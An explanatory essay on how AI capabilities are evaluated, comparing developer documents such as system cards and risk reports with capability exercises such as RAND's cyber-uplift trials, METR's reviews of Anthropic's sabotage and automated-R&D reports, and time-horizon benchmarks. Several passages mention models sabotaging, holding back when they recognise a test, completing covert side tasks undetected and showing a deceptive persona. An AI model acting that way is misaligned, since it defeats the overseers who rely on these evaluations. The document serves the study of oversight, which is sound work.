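# Documents or Capability Exercises: How Governance Measures What AI Systems Can Do

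## What documentary and performance-based evaluation are

Before a regulator clears an AI system, an insurer covers it or a company buys it, someone has to find out what it can do. They can use documentary evaluation, which means judging the system, or the company that developed it, from records that a reviewer can check, such as technical files, risk reports, logs and interview notes. They can also use performance-based evaluation, or a capability exercise, which means having the system, or people using it, attempt tasks under observation. An overseer, meaning anyone who relies on the result, might use either method to find out whether a new model gives an unskilled attacker substantial help with a cyberattack.

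Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document the developer published on 1 September, describes a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic sorts cyber risk into two tiers. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful technical help with known methods of attack, but a person must still direct a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says it is getting closer to Tier 2. Fable 5.1's filters were triggered consistently in all the cyber tests, and on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then takes over the request. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift (added ability) on cyber tasks over Opus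 4.8, and it reports no cyber test results for Fable 5.1.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a performance-based evaluation, a randomised trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on hacking challenges, half of them with leading AI models of the time and half without. On the three complete attack chains, the difference between the groups was generally not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 percentage points among technical participants. AI helped mostly in the first steps, by getting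 beginners started.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They date these capabilities to April 2026, so the first study's answer was already out of date when it came out a month later.

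The file and the exercises address slightly different questions. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with an earlier model, Opus 4.8, while RAND's trial compares people who have AI with people who do not. Finding no uplift over Opus 4.8 does not show how much Opus 4.8 itself helps, and Opus 4.6 could already do the novice's work. RAND did not test Opus 4.8, whose own filters may stop some of this. The tiers raise a similar problem. Although Tier 1 is the lower of the two, a Tier 1 model by definition gives meaningful help with active attacks, which is close to the overseer's original concern.

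### Where one method shades into the other

Documentary and performance-based evaluation overlap. Anthropic's file includes the results of many tests. In one test, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to take control of the software, in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. RAND's trial was published as a written report.

The two methods differ in whether the overseer relies on the developer's account or on performance observed by the overseer or someone it appointed. The 245 exploits are therefore documentary evidence for everyone outside Anthropic, because the company ran the test itself, as it did most of the evaluations in the file. The RAND trial is performance-based evidence for the institute that commissioned it. For a bank that reads RAND's report, the evidence is somewhere in between, because the bank has a document, but one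 written by people who watched the attempts and did not build the models.

Auditors can also combine the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In one version, auditors read internal safety documents, interview staff and then rerun a sample of the developer's own tests to check that the tests went as described. The paper calls this rerun "verification" because it confirms or refutes a specific claim, and uses "evaluation" only for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation.

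Even an overseer who watches an entire test relies on the developer's word that the tested model is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors compare statistical signatures of the two. In their scheme, an audit can earn a higher assurance level (grade of confidence) if it depends less on the company's statements.

### Validity, reliability and coverage

The vocabulary for judging both kinds of evidence comes largely from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure traits they cannot observe directly. A measure is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats validity as the basic criterion for any measuring system and notes how little attention it has received in AI evaluation.

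In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 started with crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found, and the test left out the browser's process sandbox and other layers of defence. The score of 98 per cent is therefore decent evidence that the model can turn a known crash into an exploit inside the browser's JavaScript engine, but much weaker evidence that it could break into the computer of someone browsing the web. RAND's challenges have a comparable limit because their targets were passive. Sperisen and colleagues want future exercises to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, but they concede that this will cost much more and make the result depend on the defenders' skill.

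Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, suffer from marking errors and from contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a benchmark without these faults still only estimates a capability, and may do so poorly. Capability here means what a system can do when a competent person tries to get the most out of it, as distinct from what it usually does. Documents raise the same issue, since a written policy on filtering dangerous requests is good evidence that the policy exists but fairly weak evidence that the filter works.

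A reliable measure gives about the same result when someone repeats it. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for an explicit theory of capability behind AI evaluations, notes that current systems react markedly even to small, innocuous changes in their input, so a single run can mislead. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the UK AI Security Institute's results for a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5.1, completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few runs, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for Mythos Preview and about 3 to 56 per cent for GPT-5.5, so the results provide almost no evidence of which model is better at the task.

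The evidence that both models can finish the attack at all is much stronger, and that finding matters more for the overseer's question. If a model succeeds three times in ten and its attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

Scoring has to be reliable too. ExploitGym, another benchmark in Anthropic's file, uses a model to judge whether each exploit used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that had written the exploit, though the benchmark's designers did check this kind of judge against experts' readings. Documentary evaluation has the same problem when two auditors read the same risk report and reach opposite conclusions.

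Coverage is the extent to which an evaluation tests all the abilities that matter. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis in which researchers mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities in the EU AI Act's taxonomy. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6 per cent went to the tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) and 31.2 per cent to how reliably a model performs. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development received none, so an overseer who relied only on public benchmark scores would learn very little about loss of control. The analysis did not include tests that developers run privately or with outside partners, which cover some of these abilities. Anthropic, for example, reports testing whether Mythos 5.1 can complete covert side tasks without detection.

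Gaps in coverage do less harm when the tester discloses them. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the institute's own narrow collection, and only when the model processes no more than 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task. The institute chose that cap to keep results comparable over time and acknowledges that the capped results understate what the best models can do.

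### Passing a dangerous system, blocking a safe one

Weak validity, poor reliability and thin coverage matter because they lead an overseer to pass a dangerous system or block a safe one. A statistically insignificant result makes the first error more likely, because readers easily mistake it for evidence of safety. The 18-point gain among RAND's novices may well be real, but 157 people, divided by skill and by access to AI, were probably too few to tell. An overseer who took this careful trial as clearance for the AI agents of spring 2026 would have passed a dangerous system.

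The second error is less visible, and in cybersecurity it affects defenders, who use many of the same techniques as attackers. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but its filters block the same search in compiled programs because it is more useful to attackers, who often lack the source code. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters also block people with innocent reasons for such a search. Because the model is more capable than its predecessors, the company chose a wider safety margin, accepting more wrongly blocked requests than it does with the less capable Opus 5. Widening the margin reduces one error but increases the other, and reducing both at once requires better measurement.

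### Model, deployed system and organisation

An overseer also has to decide whether to evaluate the model, the deployed system or the organisation. The model is the trained network itself. The deployed system is the model together with its tools, filters and settings. The organisation includes all the systems it runs, its computing hardware, its security and how it makes decisions.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model deployed as two different systems, an arrangement Anthropic has kept for their successors (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, to measure the model. Its claim of no uplift over Opus 4.8 is about Fable as deployed, and holds only as long as the filters work. Anthropic describes getting past them as extremely difficult, though not impossible. It is therefore a mistake to quote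 the 245 exploits as what any member of the public can obtain, or to infer from the claim about Fable that the model is weak.

RAND's first study measured deployed systems. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up requests, so the same models without safeguards might have helped them more. The second study changed both the models and the tools, replacing chatbots that advised a person with an agent that did the work. It shows how much easier the attacks had become, but not how much of the change came from better models and how much from better tools.

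A correct finding about a model can also mislead about the company behind it. Suppose an auditor had tested OpenAI's public models in August 2026 and correctly found that none could attack a well-defended target unaided. The auditor would still have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI posed little cyber risk. OpenAI was by then training and evaluating a stronger model, Astra, and monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses, those in which it acts by itself, to catch and interrupt risky actions. In September, before Astra's release, OpenAI described its assessment of the model against the company's "Critical" threshold. One way for a model to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. Brundage and colleagues call the auditor's mistake portfolio blindness, since a developer keeps many models and variants and the visible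 one may not be the riskiest.

Documents can disclose models that outsiders do not know about and so cannot test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, includes a section on unreleased models and describes in detail how the company monitors internal use. Exercises can still test some parts of an organisation. An overseer can hire penetration testers, specialists who attack a company's defences with its consent, to find out whether a thief could reach the stored model.

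### A way of measuring and a kind of rule

Performance-based evaluation is similar in name to performance-based regulation, a legal approach that sets a required outcome and lets firms choose how to reach it. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think it reasonable, for example, to hold a car's AI-assisted brakes to the same performance test as any other brakes. They doubt that uniform tests would suit general-purpose models, because these have too many uses and change too fast, and they favour management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan and run their own risk management.

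The type of rule does not determine how regulators check compliance. For example, a law might ban the general release of any model that raises novices' success rate on a given set of attacks by more than ten percentage points. This would be performance-based regulation, but the regulator might enforce it entirely by reading developers' files. Conversely, a law that only requires developers to have a procedure for managing risk could make a live exercise one of the steps. Coglianese and Crum object to writing a single standard for such a varied technology, but that is not an argument against watching a model attempt an attack before deciding about it. Variety does limit coverage, however, because the more uses a model has, the smaller the share of them that any exercise can observe.

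## How evaluation by documents works

A developer's file on a model usually holds several kinds of document. Logs contain very little of the developer's judgement, because a machine writes them as events happen. A risk report contains a great deal, because the developer uses it to argue how dangerous its current systems are. The more a document depends on judgement, the more a reviewer needs to see the records it is based on.

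| Document | What it contains | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and known weaknesses of one model at release | Which results the developer stands behind | Tests the developer ran and left out |
| Technical documentation | Design, training data, computing power, intended uses | What the developer says it built, in enough detail to check | How well the system works |
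| Safety framework | A published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards | What the developer promised in advance | Whether it kept the promise |
| Risk report | An argument about the danger from current systems, with evidence | How the developer gets from its evidence to a level of risk | Whether the evidence is complete |
| Safety case | A structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Which assumptions the conclusion rests on | Whether those assumptions hold |
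| Decision records | Minutes, sign-offs, written objections | Who knew what, and when | Conversations nobody wrote down |
| Logs | Automatic records of requests, filter actions and staff access | What happened on the systems that keep logs | Everything on systems that do not |

Documents often prove more together than separately. For example, a safety framework from March and the minutes of a June meeting might together show that a company broke its own rules by releasing a model. Laws require some of these documents, but developers choose whether to write the others, so an overseer cannot count on finding all seven.

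### A review, step by step

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of a documentary review. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. An overseer could apply METR's steps to the claim in Anthropic's system card that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

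The reviewer first lists the claims. METR divided Anthropic's case into sixteen. Three were overall conclusions, and three concerned Opus 4 itself, for example that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks. Nine each dealt with one route to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and the last was that low risk on all nine routes meant low risk overall. The Fable claim also has parts: the filters catch requests for help with attacks, Opus 4.8 answers the requests they catch, and attackers cannot easily get round the filters. Listing these parts already shows that the reviewer needs to find out what happens on some interfaces, because Opus 4.8 takes over on most of them but not all.

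Next, the reviewer traces each claim to its evidence. METR asked separately whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly and whether the reasoning supported the claim. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its safeguards as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, which METR thought was barely evidence. Anthropic also wrote that it had trained the model hard for reliability, which would make deliberate underperformance difficult, but it did not describe the training. In the Fable case, the first part of the claim rests on the cyber tests in which the filters triggered consistently. The third part rests on attempts to defeat the filters, and a reviewer would want to know who made those attempts, how long they spent and how well they succeeded.

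A summary of the evidence can be wrong, so the reviewer also samples the underlying records. METR obtained raw sample data from Anthropic's alignment assessments, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. For Fable, the reviewer would draw conversations from the logs, including ones that the filters let through, because a sample of blocked requests contains no misses. If 300 randomly chosen requests for attack help contained no miss, the reviewer could be 95 per cent confident that the filters miss fewer than 1 per cent of such requests. Even at that rate, a persistent attacker who sends hundreds of requests could get some through.

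Interviews can help fill gaps in the written record. METR questioned key employees, and early in the review it asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a questionnaire used to confirm assumptions on which the argument depends. It then followed up on particular answers, asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and what Anthropic had done about a deceptive persona in early versions of the model. For Fable, the overseer might ask the engineers who maintain the filters which kinds of request worry them, then separately ask whoever approved the release the same question. If their answers differ, the overseer knows which records to check next.

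The reviewer also has to look for evidence against the claims, because the developer has little reason to volunteer it. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team had reviewed the risk report internally, and METR read that review. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it. It raised possibilities the report had not ruled out, such as that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone ran it 1,000 times and took the most common answer. Contrary evidence on Fable could include reports from users who had got past the filters, or outside tests like those Sperisen and colleagues ran on Opus 4.6.

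Finally, the reviewer gives an opinion and states its limits. METR agreed or mostly agreed with all sixteen claims and found no issue serious enough to overturn the main conclusion. A suitably limited opinion on Fable might be that the records support the claim of no added uplift up to a given date and on the interfaces where Opus 4.8 takes over. It would not cover how much Opus 4.8 itself helps a novice.

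A review can lead a company to revise its documents before the review is finished. The first version of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its text. These corrections improved the report but hid how well the company had reasoned without help. For two reviews in 2026, METR therefore published one version based on the report as it first received it and another based on the expected revision, and recommended that readers use the first.

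### What documents do well

Evaluating a system takes little work when the reviewer reads only the documents, because the developer has already written most of them and the reviewer can reuse questions. METR's checklist for Anthropic resembled one from its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Working for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone and called the review relatively lightweight. Evaluations with deeper access take much more work. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 occupied a small team for eleven weeks.

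A second reviewer can check the first reviewer's work by reading the same documents. A live exercise is harder to check, since the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time anyone tries to repeat the exercise. Two reviewers may still disagree about what a document shows, but they can confirm that they are judging the same evidence.

A file can also make someone answerable. If a named officer signs a statement that the filters worked in every test, and the logs later show that they failed in one, a regulator has a specific false statement and a person who made it. A poor test result alone does not show that anyone lied. The signature is more useful if the statement is precise, because a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" is hard to prove false.

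Most importantly, documents cover decisions and security practices that no test of a model can reveal. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security content of Anthropic's 186-page report, highlights an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosing it led the company to revise a past risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. An outside tester might have found the gap while it was open, but could not have learned how long it had been there or that the company had missed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was grateful for alarming information that the company had no duty to reveal. He thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the company's report, provided it had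 not silently left out the worst.

Documents have also become more important as tests have become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. Three months later, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member who tracks AI's role in research. METR supplemented this information with a few tests of its own.

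### Relying on the developer's word

All the main evidence on Mythos 5.1 therefore came from Anthropic, whose model METR was assessing. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It used neither right, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments, none of which affected a conclusion. But readers know this only because METR disclosed it, and a reviewer who hopes to be given access again has some reason to soften its criticism.

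Access on these terms works best when the developer wants an honest answer. Anthropic chose most of what METR saw in 2025, and METR had few ways to discover documents that nobody mentioned. Asking the developer about whistleblowers helps a little, but the evaluator still has to rely on the developer's answer.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes the more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's cash balance against its bank statement, but there is no equivalent record for checking a claim that a model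 has no dangerous goals.

METR breaks a report into claims, and in 2025 it also urged Anthropic to make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. This gives a reviewer something definite to check, but it does not make up for the missing science.

### Weak reasoning in the February 2026 report

METR's reviews in spring 2026 show how much a careful reader can learn from documents, but METR also often drew on other evidence. In March, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, could have made the alignment assessment less sensitive. METR added that it would have been less confident if the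 public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. To judge the model's abilities, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete.

METR's May review was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development (R&D), where the company argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little information about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.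 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument itself, which concentrated on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of the work, and this could contribute to the same danger.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. An overseer who finds a bad argument in a file should therefore ask for a better one before deciding that the system is dangerous. A bad argument still needs fixing when its conclusion is true, because the same reasoning might fail on the next model.

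An outsider who read the section closely could object that it neglected partial automation, but the miscounted answer would have been much harder to find without the survey responses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including the survey, internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

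### Three accounts of one speed-up

By August, partial automation had become the central issue. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its new risk report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production systems. Anthropic also said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

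METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to do its own calculation, which put one leading indicator at 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two".

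The public wording would have been accurate whether the true figure was 1.3 or 1.97. Even a careful reader could not have told from the text which was closer, or that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed two.

Both versions drew on about fifteen interviews METR held with Anthropic staff and on data Anthropic gave METR: benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the real figure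 were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

The public part of the case depends mostly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

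Including unreleased models made a considerable difference because they rule out the view that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view. METR could also see when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so these models could be placed on the same timeline as the released ones.

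Anthropic's figure and METR's measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the total acceleration was twofold, AI's share would bring the pace to about 1.7 or 1.8 times the earlier rate, depending on how the gain is divided. That is below two, but Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number. METR's estimate therefore does not show that Anthropic's public sentence was false, but it does show that the sentence was a poor guide to how close the company was to the threshold.

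The line matters because Anthropic's safety framework includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then. Cotra went further in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, judging from METR's assessment and the framework's text that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

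METR based its estimate on unusually good documents. It did not try the unreleased models and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to. In May, reading documents, some of them non-public, had been enough to find that an argument was weak. But testing the central number in the August report required the company's internal data, which very few overseers have ever seen.

### Redaction

The public received much less than METR did. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both November documents, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR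 published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence is reasonable. If the evidence explains how a company doubled its pace, publishing it might help others do the same, and faster AI research is the risk at issue. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes a compromise in which evaluators get access like that of employees and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. In November the public got the conclusions but little of the evidence. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement on material that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

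Earlier redactions had mattered less. In 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between commercial interests and transparency, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found them small and reasonable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can use such statements to judge how far to discount the published version.

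Reviews of redactions do not cover what a developer never put in the report. The February section on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, even though much of its evidence was private. When a developer omits evidence instead of redacting it, readers have no sign that anything is missing.

### Files that go out of date

A file describes a system at one point in time, and developers often change the system before reviewers finish reading the file. When METR criticised the February report in May, its conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic already had a more capable model, Mythos Preview. The pilot assessment of four companies covered the month to 16 March and came out on 19 May.

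The November review has the same problem. METR judged that catastrophic risk was low, but it was judging models as of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier, and Anthropic had since released Mythos 5.1. If the company was improving its models at twice the old rate, those sixteen weeks contained as much progress as about thirty-two weeks would have before. A review that takes a fixed time to write therefore falls further behind as development speeds up. METR reduced the delay by publishing the acceleration assessment, whose fieldwork had ended only a week before.

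A developer can also write a report so that it stays valid for longer. In 2025 Anthropic specified which future models its conclusions on sabotage would cover, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was among them. This avoided a second full review, but only because METR had seen how Opus 4.1 differed from the earlier model. Anthropic had redacted those details from the public version, so an outside reader could not have checked whether the conclusions still applied.

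## How evaluation by capability exercise works

An overseer who doubts that a file still describes the current model can test the model instead. The tester must decide which threat or use to examine, which tasks represent it, what tools and computing time the model gets, and how to score the attempts, and each decision limits what the result can prove.

### From a threat to a claim

The question "Can this model hack?" is too vague to test. Aguirre and colleagues asked about attackers less skilled than expert security researchers, so they knew whom to recruit. Their answer does not apply to a skilled criminal gang, which might need help only with the hardest step of an attack. A buyer would start from an intended use, such as settling billing complaints, and would need quite different tasks.

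The tasks have to resemble the threat or use closely enough for the result to matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes software tasks that are self-contained and clearly specified, so that a program can mark them. Most real work is messier, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, so results on clean tasks can overstate how well a model would do in practice. A faulty task can understate a model's ability, because a bug that makes the task impossible to finish looks like a failure by the model.

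The evaluator also chooses the tools and sets the budget. A model without a command line can describe an attack but cannot carry one out. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a task scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress.

Elicitation is the effort spent on drawing out a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. METR does this on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Tuning the scaffold on the scored tasks would inflate the results. A model will look weaker than it is if there is too little elicitation, or if it recognises the test and holds back.

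Scoring requires both automated checks and human review. METR uses models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for runs in which the agent got a passing score without doing the task. Several people then review the suspicious runs. They also check whether the model had enough tokens. About 1,000 runs should take a day, but because of broken infrastructure and faulty tasks, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

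A score is easier to interpret when the evaluator knows how people do on the same tasks. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It thinks these times are probably too long, because the professionals know less about the task than someone who does such work every day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies more on estimates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses timed attempts by experts for a little over a third of its tasks and experts' estimates for the rest.

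Finally, the evaluator has to turn the score into a claim. Brundage and colleagues criticise public information about AI systems for rarely giving the precise conditions of a test or showing whether its conclusions generalise. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. For an exercise, the assumptions would include the model version, the tools, the token budget and the kind of task.

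### Question benchmarks

Sets of questions are the least realistic exercises, but they are easy to repeat, so they are good for measuring consistency. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

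The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On that measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent. If each try had failed independently at their average rate of about 3 per cent, the average would have been about 60 per cent. It was higher because the failures were concentrated on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times.

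Models that score similarly on single tries can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. Refusals, which the researchers counted as failures, accounted for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall. Grading errors probably mattered less. A model graded the answers, and when a second company's model checked those marked wrong, it flagged only 3 per cent as possibly correct.

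A buyer who wants software to process invoices unattended should look at how consistently it succeeds. An overseer worried about attackers should usually look at the chance of at least one success, because attackers can keep trying.

Neither figure estimates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human testers solved 91 per cent of the original prompts in the final set, even after the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three of four people solved.

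### Long agent tasks and the time horizon

In longer exercises, a model uses tools to work through a task step by step. METR summarises the results as a time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a logistic curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's 50 per cent horizon is *h*, the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *b* is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

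*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so this figure does not mean that Opus 4.5 can work alone for nearly five hours. Models usually finish much faster than people.

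A model does not have an even chance on every task as long as its time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the horizon is weak evidence about other work.

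The estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. METR (2026) attributed much of the uncertainty to its supply of tasks, which numbered about 230, with none longer than 30 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent one. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves would cut the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent, or as much as double the 80 per cent horizon.

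The method becomes unreliable once a model can complete almost every task in the set. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted success curve falls to half, and a model that rarely fails provides too few failures to locate that point. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For a model at that level, the lower end of the interval around its estimated horizon is still informative, but the upper end depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

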